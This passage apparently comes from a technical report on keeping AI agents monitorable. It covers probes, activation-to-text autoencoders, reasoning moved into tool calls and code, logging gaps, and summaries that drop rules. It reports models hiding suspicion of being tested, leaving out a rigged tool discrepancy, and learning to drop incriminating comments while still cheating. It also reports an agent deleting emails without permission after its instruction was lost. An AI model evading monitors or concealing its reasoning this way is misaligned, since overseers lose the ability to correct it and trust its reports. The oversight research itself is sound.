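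| Task | Parameters | Ordinary prompt, 4 → 8 loops | Told to hide the cue, 4 → 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 1.4B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 54.4% → 43.6% |
| Engineering | 2.6B | 55.8% → 56.2% | 47.1% → 43.1% |
| Logic | 1.4B | 75.3% → 64.6% | 77.9% → 41.8% |
| Logic | 2.6B | 73.2% → 71.0% | 73.6% → 57.9% |
| Science | 1.4B | 49.5% → 32.8% | 40.8% → 23.6% |
| Science | 2.6B | 66.2% → 50.0% | 52.2% → 43.8% |

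The ordinary prompts matter more to an overseer worried about reasoning that drifts out of view by itself. On those prompts, the smaller model lost 7 to 17 points, while the larger one had a large drop only on science. Scores on ordinary prompts stayed above 98% at both depths for the three tasks with a fact or preference. Health and safety questions showed no consistent decline.

Extra loops didn't consistently shorten the CoTs, so shorter CoTs don't explain the losses. In the examples the researchers read, the models at greater depth tended to treat the user's guess as a check on their own work or to leave it out. But the researchers ran each question only four times per condition and kept only questions where the cue seemed to help. Guan and colleagues found that this kind of selection lets in questions where the cue had no real effect, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

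The pattern was different for action monitoring, where the monitor was given only the model's final answers. With ordinary prompts, the monitor's score on the smaller model fell at eight loops on exactly the tasks where the CoT had stayed readable. It dropped from 46.2% to 2.6% on preferences, from 93.5% to 31.8% on legal judgments and from 79.3% to 61.9% on knowledge. In one example, the model had to choose a morning routine for someone who likes to start the day on autopilot. At four loops its final answer explained the choice in 156 tokens. At eight it gave only the letter, though the CoT still discussed the preference. The monitor's scores did not collapse in this way for the larger model.

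Looping alone doesn't seem to make a model hard to monitor. The researchers compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its layers twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. With ordinary prompts, Nanbeige4.2-3B averaged 81% on CoT monitorability, compared with 66% to 77% for the others. The models differ in training as well as design, so the comparison can't rule out a modest effect of looping, but it makes a large one unlikely.

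### When the model writes no reasoning at all

Latent reasoning removes the CoT itself. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared four versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. One wrote a CoT, one answered directly, and two used designs called CODI and SIM-CoT, which replace the CoT with six internal states. SIM-CoT also trains a decoder to translate each state into a written step.

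The models answered school maths problems and common-sense questions, with and without a hint such as "I think the answer is 1020". The hint was always correct. A monitor could have caught reliance on a wrong hint just by comparing the model's answer with the hint, but a model that gives the right answer may have worked it out. The researchers counted a case as reliance on the hint only if adding the hint changed the model's answer to match it.

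They compared four kinds of monitor. The simplest flagged every answer that matched the hint. The second was an off-the-shelf language model that read the written CoT. The third was a language model fine-tuned on labelled cases, which read whatever text was available. The fourth was a probe on the activations at the answer tokens. The table gives average scores for the fine-tuned text monitor and the probe. A score is the chance that the monitor ranks a random case of reliance above a random case without it, so guessing scores 0.5. In each cell, the first number is for the monitor's training dataset and the second is for a new dataset of the same general kind.

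| How the model reasons | Maths, text monitor | Maths, probe | Common sense, text monitor | Common sense, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written CoT | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.68 → 0.64 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| No reasoning steps | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.90 | 0.71 → 0.67 | 0.94 → 0.88 |
| Latent, CODI | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.78 → 0.64 | 0.91 → 0.74 |
| Latent, SIM-CoT | 0.81 → 0.78 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.79 → 0.62 | 0.78 → 0.53 |

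Ferreira and colleagues found that probing the answer tokens was the most consistent method across tasks and ways of reasoning. In maths, it worked about equally well whether or not the model had written out its reasoning. The written CoT helped the text monitor in maths because hints left contradictions in it. In one CoT, for example, the model calculated 80 and then answered 60. The last calculation disagreed with the answer in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and 4% of the others. The CoTs for common-sense questions had fewer contradictions, since a model can find a plausible argument for almost any option.

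The researchers also tried translating the internal states into the words they most resembled. For maths this often produced numbers from the calculation, and a text monitor that read them scored 0.89, close to its result on written reasoning. For common-sense questions, the translations were of little use. The most frequent were words like "typically" and "especially" for CODI, and fragments like "h" and "es" for SIM-CoT. SIM-CoT's purpose-built decoder did no better, as it kept producing steps that began with "People".

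These results are encouraging, but the setting was easy for a probe. The researchers had to fine-tune the models to rely on hints, because the original latent models mostly didn't. They then trained the probe on labelled examples of that one behaviour. On new common-sense questions, the probe for SIM-CoT was barely better than guessing and worse than the simple rule of flagging every answer that matches the hint.

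### How a linear probe works

The simplest kind of probe is linear. It multiplies each number in a token's activations by a weight, adds up the results, and averages over the tokens:

score = b + average over tokens of (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d)

Here x₁ to x_d are the activations at one layer, w₁ to w_d are the probe's weights, and b is a constant. The monitor flags the text if the score is above a threshold. If a token had only three activations, 0.5, −1 and 2, and the weights were 2, 1 and 1.5, the token would contribute 1 − 1 + 3 = 3. A real model has thousands of activations per token at each layer. To train the probe, researchers collect activations from labelled good and bad cases and adjust the weights until the bad cases score higher.

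A probe takes almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Running one requires access to those activations, which usually only the supplier has. The billing company can't probe a model it reaches only through the supplier's servers.

Labels are often the harder requirement to meet. If one episode in 10,000 is bad, someone would have to read about a million episodes to find 100 real examples. Developers therefore tend to train probes on constructed cases, and the common-sense results show how much performance can drop when the cases change.

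A probe also detects only what its trainers labelled. In the billing job, there was no reason to expect a probe for cheating to flag the folder the subagent skipped. A probe's output is only a score, which doesn't show whether it has detected the behaviour itself or something that usually occurs with it.

### What happened when Google put probes into production

The best-documented production case comes from Google DeepMind. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best ones were about as accurate as a language model reading the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The results informed probes that Google now runs on the Gemini models people use.

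The plain linear probe had a serious weakness, though. The table compares it with the design the researchers selected and with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a reader:

| Error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks built up over several messages missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
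| Short harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The linear probe missed nearly every attack in long prompts because it averages its scores over all the tokens. Suppose an attack takes up 200 tokens of a million-token prompt. If each of those tokens scores 50 and the rest score zero, the average is 0.01.

The selected probe avoids this by scoring every run of ten tokens and keeping the highest score. It also passes the activations through a small neural network first, so it isn't purely linear. Keeping the highest score can cause false alarms, because a long text gives the probe many chances to be wrong. One such design flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much.

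An agent that works for hours would pose the same difficulty, because one bad decision may sit among hundreds of thousands of ordinary tokens. But Kramár and colleagues tested their probes only on what users typed. They left for later work both monitoring the model's output and raising a flag partway through it. Their study is good evidence that a company can afford to probe everything, but much weaker evidence that probes will find a model's unwritten reasoning.

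### Turning activations into text

A probe tests for something chosen in advance, so a readable description of the activations would be more useful when an overseer doesn't know what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get one. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) contrasts the method with earlier interpretability tools, whose output is itself complex.

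A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both made from the model under study. The first takes the activations for one token at one layer and writes a short description of them. The second reads only that description and tries to recreate the original numbers. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a closer match. The researchers measure the match as the fraction of variance explained:

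fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean)

Always guessing the average activations would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders in the study reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

That measure doesn't require the description to make sense to a person, so the two models could develop a private code, and some early runs produced garbled text. The researchers now start both models on ordinary summaries written by Claude and penalise the first for drifting too far. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning.

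The autoencoder's text can contain false sentences even when the reconstruction is good. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the autoencoder named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Such errors were common and didn't become rarer with training. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

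### What autoencoders found in real audits

Anthropic used the method while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model had to do a sum with a code tool that testers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out 491 before it called the tool. A separate method, which traces the internal features behind an output, supported this. A component map based on the log would have placed the calculation in the tool, when the model had done it in its activations.

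An early version of the model sometimes replied in Russian to questions in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as though the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. That led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

The researchers also looked for signs that Claude thought it was being tested. They described the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations.

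Nobody can check these results against what the model "really" believed, so the researchers instead made the test prompts more realistic, which should make a model less suspicious. The number of flags generally fell or stayed the same. On one evaluation, the method found less suspicion than reading the text did, because it sampled only 50 tokens of a response several thousand tokens long. Reading activations therefore doesn't replace reading the CoT.

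There is also some causal evidence. Claude had to complete a couplet after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", converted both versions back into activations, and shifted the model's activations in the direction of the difference. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, so the description had captured some, but not all, of what the next line depended on.

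The amount of computation required limits how widely anyone can use the method. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover much longer transcripts in full. Training also takes a lot of computation. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the reinforcement learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

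The choice of layer also matters. In a test where agents had to discover why a model misbehaved, an autoencoder at a middle layer revealed the underlying cause, but one at a later layer showed only some of the resulting habits. Some information may also have no natural expression in words, and a probe might detect it where an autoencoder would not.

### Whether these methods can replace reading the CoT

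Taylor and colleagues judged in May 2026 that methods for reading a model's internals were a promising backstop but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. They noted that simple probes were entering production for some uses, while more advanced methods were still experimental. The chain of thought was still the most informative signal they had.

That judgement came four months before GPT-6 Astra, whose CoTs often reveal much less of its reasoning. The need for a replacement has grown since, but the evidence here doesn't show that one is ready. Probes take little enough compute to run on everything, but they are unreliable on unfamiliar cases. Autoencoders can find things nobody thought to look for, but they take too much compute to run constantly, and someone has to check their output. UK AISI advises developers to invest in such techniques now as fallbacks and to work to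 preserve the channels they already have.

### Why a good probe still raises mostly false alarms

Even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 1 episode in 10,000 is bad, and that a probe catches 90% of bad episodes and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The number of false alarms for each true one is:

(share harmless × false alarm rate) / (share bad × detection rate) = (0.9999 × 0.01) / (0.0001 × 0.9) ≈ 111

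A 1% false alarm rate is realistic. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of short everyday prompts. A person who had to investigate every flag would review more than a hundred harmless episodes for each bad one, and would probably start to skim.

A second-stage reader, usually a language model, can examine the flagged episodes before a person sees them. Suppose it recognises 90% of the bad episodes it receives and wrongly keeps 2% of the harmless ones. For a million episodes, the numbers are:

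| Stage | Bad episodes | Harmless episodes | False alarms per true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All episodes | 100 | 999,900 | |
| Flagged by the probe | 90 | 9,999 | 111 |
| Kept by the reader | 81 | 200 | 2.5 |

People now have 281 episodes to investigate instead of 10,089, and the expensive reader has examined only about 1% of the traffic. Adding the reader also means missing nine more bad episodes. To get the same ratio of bad episodes to false alarms from the probe alone, its developers would have to cut its false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.02% without missing any more bad episodes.

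Kramár and colleagues tested a slightly different system, which used the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and sent only the prompts with scores in between to Gemini. With about 8% of prompts going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the system made fewer errors than the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

The calculation above also assumes that the reader can dismiss flagged harmless episodes as easily as other harmless ones. They may be harder to dismiss, since the probe has already misclassified them. If the reader wrongly kept 20% of them, there would be about 25 false alarms for each true one.

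A more serious problem is that a reader that sees only text may dismiss correct alarms. The overseer added the probe because some reasoning never reaches the text, and in those cases the reader may find nothing wrong. If 40% of the 90 bad episodes left no evidence in the text, the reader could recognise at most 54 of them. At its 90% rate it would keep about 49, so the two stages together would catch roughly half of the original 100.

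An overseer with access to the model could also give the reader autoencoder descriptions. Describing 50 tokens from every episode would take 25 billion tokens, but describing them only for flagged episodes would take about 250 million. The descriptions would give the reader some evidence of what the probe reacted to, though mistakes in them could cause new false alarms. Before relying on this method, the overseer should test it on episodes where the deciding step is known but never appeared in the text.

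## Follow reasoning into tool calls and code

Reasoning that is missing from the CoT may not be in the activations either. An agent can write out its reasoning inside a script, have a program do the work, or try things until one succeeds. Much of this leaves ordinary text, which an overseer can often recover more easily than anything in the activations.

In the billing job, the agent's script recalculated 40,000 old invoices, and the decisive step was connecting the wrong totals with discounts. The agent could have made that connection in several ways:

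- It guesses the cause and writes it in a comment, a note in the program that the interpreter ignores: "The total may be rounded before the discount." The script then checks the guess.
- It has no guess, so its script compares right and wrong invoices on 30 fields, such as currency and region, and prints the field that best separates them.
- It edits the billing code and reruns the script after each edit. The script finds 312 wrong totals after the first edit, 190 after the second and none after the third.

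| How the agent finds the cause | CoT-only monitor | Action-only monitor | Full-context monitor | Where the decisive step appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes it in a comment | A plan to check old invoices | The comment, the script and the result | All of these | **In the tool argument** |
| Lets the interpreter find it | A plan to compare fields | The script and the printed field, but not how close the other 29 came | The plan, the script and the printed field | **Inside the interpreter, which prints only the result** |
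| Tries three edits | Perhaps "try another order" | Each edit and its count | The edits, the counts and any stated reasons | **Across the three edits and their results** |

Widening the monitor's scope helps least when the interpreter finds the cause, because nobody ever wrote the comparison down.

### Working written outside the chain of thought

A model produces its CoT, tool calls and answer as one stream of text. *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) explains that markers in the stream set off the reasoning, and that the model has merely learned to put its scratch work there. If an operator turns the reasoning off, the model may do the same work elsewhere. Ronacher mentions older models that wrote their thoughts into command-line calls and sent them to a destination that discards all input. A CoT-only monitor would have missed these thoughts, which were fully visible in the tool calls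 that an action-only monitor reads.

*Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models still reason in their visible answers when thinking is off or at its lowest setting. Six models answered standard test questions, and another model, GPT-5.5, judged whether the text around each answer contained at least one step of inference. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5.5's judgments 98.8% of the time on average.

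| Type of question | Answers with visible inference, thinking off | Same, when also told to answer without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.15% | 0.12% |
| Multiple choice | 45.57% | 5.39% |
| Open-ended | 99.69% | 62.00% |

The open-ended questions were all maths, which accounts for part of the pattern. When the researchers gave one model the same numerical questions in all three forms, it wrote out some inference in 37% of its yes-or-no answers, 87% of its multiple-choice answers and 90% of its open-ended ones. Offering the model an answer to check reduces the written working, but the effect is smaller than the differences in the table.

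On open-ended questions, the strict instruction also lowered accuracy by about 15 points in the five models whose thinking can be turned off completely, so the models probably needed some of the text to answer correctly. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) had reported that models could skip their thinking and still do about as well, given enough attempts at each problem. But Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) note in *Capable yet Parsimonious* that those models still wrote step-by-step solutions in their answers.

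Luo and colleagues tested whether models can reason in a tool argument instead of the CoT. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 25.0% of 80 competition maths problems. When it could write in the free-text argument of a tool that did nothing, it solved 91.3%, close to its 97.5% with normal reasoning. On programming problems, its score rose from 47% to 90%, the same as with normal reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 gained less on the maths problems, from 72.5% to 85.0%, because it already solved most of them without the tool.

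The experiment required the models to start by using the tool, so it shows that they can reason in tool calls but not how often they would choose to. When measuring a no-CoT time horizon, a tester has to read the tool calls and the answer as well as check the reasoning token count, because a provider may report zero reasoning tokens while a tool argument contains pages of reasoning.

Some harnesses include a tool specifically for reasoning. Anthropic introduced a "think" tool in 2025 to let Claude reason between actions. According to the definition Willison (2025) quotes in *The "think" tool*, it only adds a thought to the log. Anthropic now recommends Claude's built-in thinking in most cases, and Docker's *Think Tool* documentation calls such a tool unnecessary for models that can already reason. An overseer whose harness still has one should send its contents to the CoT monitor, which would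 otherwise miss them.

A monitor may struggle to follow a model's working even when it receives it. Luo and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's working was the shortest and densest of the four models they compared. To check that 420,261 divided by 101 is 4,161, Sol wrote out the multiplication, while Astra wrote the numbers and "yes". Some weaker models given Astra's working failed to produce an answer that it already stated, though stronger models had little trouble. A weaker monitor may therefore miss things in Astra's tool arguments that a more capable one would catch.

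### Reasoning in code and comments when thinking is short

Developers have reasons to limit how much an agent thinks before acting. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) includes a prompt that limits the agent's thinking to under 100 words before each step. A harder decision might not fit in 100 words, and the agent could then continue its reasoning in a code comment.

*Broken Chains* (2026) reports the closest experiment. Su, Purushothaman and colleagues told four models to solve maths problems by reasoning only in code, only in comments, in both or in neither, and compared these with ordinary CoT. They then cut each model's token budget to between 10% and 70% of what it had used without a limit.

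Without a budget limit, comments did as well as or better than an ordinary CoT in most cases, so moving a model's working into comments need not hurt its performance. Under a limit, performance depended heavily on the format. At 30% of the usual budget, Gemini 3 Flash scored 43% with code and 0% with comments. Su and colleagues suggest that half-finished code still conveys a plan, while a half-finished sentence may not. But in the code condition they got the answers by running the code, so the interpreter may have done work that the models had to write out in comments.

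A model could also score lower with a CoT cut short than with none. At half its usual budget, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% with a CoT and 53% when it answered directly. A developer who saw that result might reasonably turn off written reasoning, leaving a CoT monitor with nothing to read.

*Think Anywhere in Code Generation* (2026) has models stop to reason at any point in the code they are writing. The program must still run without these passages. If the harness removes them before saving the file, a monitor that reads only saved files will miss all of this reasoning.

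None of these studies measured how often a working agent moves its reasoning into comments unprompted. Su and colleagues imposed the format, and Ronacher's account is one developer's observation of older models. An overseer would have to measure the rate in their own agent's logs.

### Calculations that never become text

Developers also tell models to shift work from their written reasoning to tools. One prompt in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on that model, allows up to 20 runs of Python code during the model's thinking and adds: "Keep your reasoning succinct; let the code do the heavy lifting." An action-only monitor can read the code and its printed output, but no text monitor can read values that exist only while the program runs.

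Scripts can also call other tools. Anthropic gives the example of checking whether 20 employees have kept to their budgets. In the older approach, Claude makes 20 requests and reads thousands of expense items. With what Anthropic calls programmatic tool calling, Claude writes one script that makes all 20 requests and returns only the employees who overspent, so it reads a few lines instead of hundreds of kilobytes. On tests of difficult web searches, this cut input tokens by 24% and improved performance by 11% on average, so developers have good commercial reasons to adopt it.

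The overseer can often still get the missing data. When Claude's script calls one of the developer's tools, Anthropic's service pauses the script and requests the result from the developer's software. The result goes to the script without entering Claude's context, but the developer's software handles it and can log it. A monitor that receives only what the model received would miss an expense item that the script wrongly discarded, but could find it if it also received the tool results.

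Researchers have less evidence on whether tools replace written reasoning. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases where written reasoning replaced a tool. With thinking on, the model in charge sometimes attempted a whole calculation in its CoT, got it wrong and never called the code tool, which it used correctly with thinking off. This suggests that written reasoning and tool use can substitute for each other, but the cases are selected failures and don't show how often this happens.

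An overseer can use a measure from *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025) to track how much of an agent's reasoning happens in code. A language model reads the record of a run and rates that share from 0 (none) to 100 (all). If the billing agent's average rose from 20 to 60 after an update, a CoT-only monitor would probably be missing much more than before. The rating is one model's judgement, though, and doesn't measure whether anyone could follow the code.

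A correct result from a script is also weak evidence of how well the model understood the problem. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a study of how reasoning models handle puzzles, barred tools because the puzzles have well-known algorithms, which a model with an interpreter could reproduce from memory and run. An overseer who needs to know why a script gave its answer can rerun it on the same data and print the intermediate values. Searches are harder to repeat because their results may change, so the harness should save what each search returned.

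### Answers found by trial and error

An agent that runs the tests after every edit doesn't have to work out in advance which edit is right. It can choose largely by the test results, and its CoT may contain little more than "try the other order". No single call looks important, so the monitor needs to see all the edits and results in sequence.

That matters because trial and error can produce a fix that satisfies the tests and nothing else. If the billing agent had stopped as soon as all its tests passed, nothing would have prompted it to check refunds, which the tests didn't cover. A monitor that read the whole sequence could detect that the agent never explained why the third edit worked.

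Monitors make mistakes with such sequences. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks that it couldn't complete honestly, the monitor sometimes wrongly flagged runs in which Sol had tried a cheat and then removed it. In another test, a monitor couldn't determine from Sol's long CoTs whether a user had approved an action before or after Sol ran the code. CoT-only monitors also flagged actions that a user had approved in a later message the monitors didn't have access to.

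The monitor may not receive the whole sequence of actions. According to OpenAI, some API requests carry no lasting conversation identifier, so its monitor reads each request but can't join them into one run or pause the conversation automatically. A company that uses the API this way has to record the order of requests itself. AISI also has preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning becomes less legible in the later turns of long tasks, which would make the order of actions more important.

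This way for reasoning to leave the CoT has the least evidence behind it. None of the studies above measured how much of an agent's success comes from trying things, or how well monitors reconstruct what it learned.

### What OpenAI found with each monitor scope

OpenAI's tests of Astra under ordinary conditions give the best available comparison of the three scopes. The monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol at a high reasoning setting. The system card describes each scope in terms of recall (the true positive rate) but plots the results as g-mean² and gives no recall figure for any scope.

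Astra scored lower than Sol with the CoT-only and full-context monitors, but higher with the action-only monitor.

Despite the higher action-only scores, monitors that could read the CoT still did substantially better in these tests than those limited to actions, so the scores don't show that an overseer can do without it. In a test of whether models ask for confirmation before acting, most of Astra's advantage at one setting came from two cases that the monitor missed for Sol. The gain looks real on a set of encoded science questions, where Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them, as they did on the health questions about a patient's opinion.

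The full-context score fell. It should have stayed about the same if Astra had only moved its reasoning from the CoT into its tool calls and answers, because the full-context monitor reads all three. Astra also has a longer no-CoT time horizon, on tasks that require an immediate number and so leave it no tool call or long answer to reason in. Both results suggest that a good part of the missing reasoning is in the activations or no longer happens at all.

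OpenAI expects action-only monitors to catch most highly destructive actions, because those actions are incriminating by themselves. The monitors are less effective when an agent does poor work. If the billing agent skips a folder, its tool calls show the omission but not whether it was deliberate.

### Why grading actions puts pressure on reasoning

Developers can try to protect the CoT by never grading it, but they have to grade what an agent does to the outside world. Reasoning and actions are harder to separate now that models mix their reasoning with tool use and messages. Pachocki writes in *An Alien Mind* that many of these exchanges need supervision, which blurs the boundary OpenAI wants to keep around the CoT.

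Suppose a developer trains the billing agent with a grader that reads its scripts. In one attempt, the agent writes the comment "Skip credit notes, too slow to check" and loses points. As in Google's small training run with a graded CoT, the agent may learn to drop the comment but keep skipping the credit notes.

Hiding the CoT from the grader doesn't solve this, because the comment is in a tool argument. The developer could easily remove comments before grading, but the grader still needs the code, and its names and structure also reflect how the agent thought about the problem. The developer can hide a think tool's contents completely, since they affect nothing outside the model, as long as someone remembers that they are reasoning and not an action.

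Messages are the hardest case. If the agent tells a customer, "I assumed that your discount came first," the developer can't remove the sentence before grading, because the customer will act on it. A grader that rewards confident replies would teach the agent to leave out such admissions, and then neither the customer nor a monitor would see them.

Pachocki can see OpenAI's training runs, and the mechanism he describes is plausible. But he gives no figures for how much of a model's reasoning now happens in these exchanges or how much grading them has changed that reasoning, and there is no public measurement of the size of the effect.

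### How the log loses the decisive step

Even a full-context monitor depends on the software that records the run, and that software can lose code without anyone noticing. In newer versions of Claude's web search, Claude runs code to filter the results before they reach its context. Anthropic's service sets this up automatically, so a developer may not know that any code is running. Symfony warns that its library for connecting to Claude doesn't convert the records of this code when it translates responses. If a company builds its log from the translated responses, the log will lack the code that filtered the search results. The company should log the original responses instead.

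Logging software may truncate long tool-call arguments. Suppose it keeps the first 2,000 characters of a 6,000-character script, and the line that excludes credit notes starts at character 4,800. The interpreter runs the whole script, but the monitor reads only the first third and may find nothing wrong. The harness should store the full argument separately and record its length, so the monitor can tell when text is missing.

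**Unlogged interpreter state.** Some interpreters keep their variables from one call to the next, and newer versions of Claude's code tool can do this. In its second call, the billing agent might store a list of invoice types to skip. Its ninth call might then be a single line that totals everything not on the list. Someone who read only the ninth call couldn't know what it left out. Even the full log might not show this if the agent built the list from data that has since changed. The harness can save the variables after each call, or it can restart the interpreter each time so every script has to be complete. Restarting is simpler, but the agent would have to reload all 40,000 invoices for every call. Files that the script leaves behind need a separate record.

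**Scripts can be too long for the monitor.** An agent that writes 200 scripts a day, each with 400 lines of about 12 tokens, produces 960,000 tokens of code daily. Axios quotes a researcher who says agents now generate too much activity for people to monitor without AI. But an AI monitor can also miss problems if the harness splits a long script into parts. It may read a harmless-looking rule in one part and never connect it with the line in another part that applies the rule to every refund. A search tool helps by letting the monitor look up where the script uses each rule. The log should mark any code the monitor didn't read, because otherwise the absence of a flag will look like a clean result.

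## Follow reasoning into notes, summaries and retrieval stores

A script affects the run it belongs to, but text that an agent saves can affect what agents do weeks later. By then the monitor is reading a different session, and the reasons for those actions may be in a record that the monitor doesn't receive.

Agents keep state outside the context window in four main ways:

- Notes and plan files, which the agent writes and later reopens. In one design that Zhou and colleagues describe, files are the only authoritative record of the task. At each step the agent reads a snapshot of its workspace and a few recent actions instead of its history.
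- Automatic summaries, like the page that replaces the billing agent's full context. Developers call this compaction.
- Retrieval stores, such as the billing company's searchable old bug reports.
- Vector memory, in which a model saves lists of numbers that it has learned to write and read.

### How a conclusion loses its reasons

On Monday a subagent tells the billing agent that three places use the rounding function and all are safe to change, and the billing agent saves this reply in its notes. The reply is wrong because the subagent's search skipped the refund code. On Thursday the company asks for support for a currency with three decimal places. In a new session, the billing agent opens the notes and writes, "Three places use this function, all safe to change. I'll edit it."

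This CoT is short and accurate, since the agent did go ahead because of the note. A full-context monitor receives the request, the note, the CoT and the edit, and finds nothing wrong with them. Reading Thursday's activations wouldn't help either, because the agent only looked something up that day. The mistake is in Monday's search, and nothing the monitor receives would prompt it to open that log.

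Copying makes this worse. If Thursday's summary repeats the sentence and a later job saves it again, the sentence looks like an established fact about the code, and readers can no longer see who wrote it.

### The changing-locks experiment

How much a saved conclusion matters depends on whether the agent thinks again before acting. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested this with a small file system. An agent had to move every unlocked log file into an archive without touching a locked one. It saw which files were locked at the start. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flipped the lock on a random file and announced the file's name but not its new state. The full history stayed in the prompt, so the agent could always work out which files were locked. For example, a file that started unlocked and has flipped once is locked.

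The researchers used two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. They turned reasoning on or off and separately varied how much earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. They then counted how many of the agent's attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked file.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning before acting | 22.8% | 15.2% |
| Reasoning before each action | 1.4% to 2.3% | 3.4% to 4.8% |

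The ranges in the second row cover three settings, from keeping all earlier reasoning to deleting it every turn. In these eight-turn runs, nearly all the benefit for Qwen3-8B came from reasoning at the moment of action. Keeping old reasoning mattered more in sixteen-turn runs, where it lowered Qwen3-8B's rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

Old reasoning also helped models that acted without thinking. Across 400 saved decisions, it cut violations from 21 to 5 for Qwen3-8B and from 39 to 5 for Qwen3.5-9B, partly because the models attempted fewer moves.

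Notes caused errors once they went out of date. For each model, Mouseli and Moayedi chose 75 moments when its own earlier reply correctly described a file as unlocked, then had the background job lock that file. Acting without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file 31 times with its notes in the prompt and only 10 times without them. When it reasoned first, it moved the file 21 times with the notes. In all 21 cases, the file's lock status had also changed earlier, and the model seems to have confused the new announcement with an old one. In a rerun, numbering the announcements halved such errors from 26 to 13.

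In another test, the researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, had the model reason about each, and swapped the reasoning. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when it had its own reasoning. When given the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the file in 43 of 114 pairs, even though its history showed that the file was locked. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 41 of 104. When the file's lock status had changed since the start, Qwen3-8B still followed the inserted reasoning, but Qwen3.5-9B usually left the file in place with either reasoning.

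When these models reasoned before acting, what they wrote largely determined what they did, so their reasoning would have been useful to a monitor. A saved note is most dangerous when the agent acts on it without fresh reasoning, and an overseer can check the logs for this.

The experiment tested only two small models from one developer, and a frontier model might track three locks in its activations. Mouseli and Moayedi also didn't test monitors. Their "notes" were earlier replies in the same prompt, which still contained all the evidence. Thursday's billing session has the note but not the evidence, so stored reasoning probably matters more there. The researchers suggest the same for agents that no longer have their earlier observations.

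### What automatic summaries lose

A summary keeps what the next step seems to need. That tends to be the goal and the current progress, while rules about how to do the work get lost.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how many rules are lost in summaries when agents rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary draws on the one before, so a lost rule rarely comes back. The prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but GPT-5.3-Codex still left out 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51.

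The pattern also appears in real work. The same researchers took 269 user instructions from 44 coding sessions and checked whether the next summary kept them. The summaries omitted about 6% of the instructions on what to build, but 36% of those on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. An agent can work out from its files what it is building, but an instruction like "don't touch the refund code" may exist only in the conversation.

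When a summary drops a rule, an agent may stop following it. In an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to." The agent deleted nothing before its context was summarised. Afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports that policy violations rose from zero to 30% after one summary, but stayed at zero when the policy survived.

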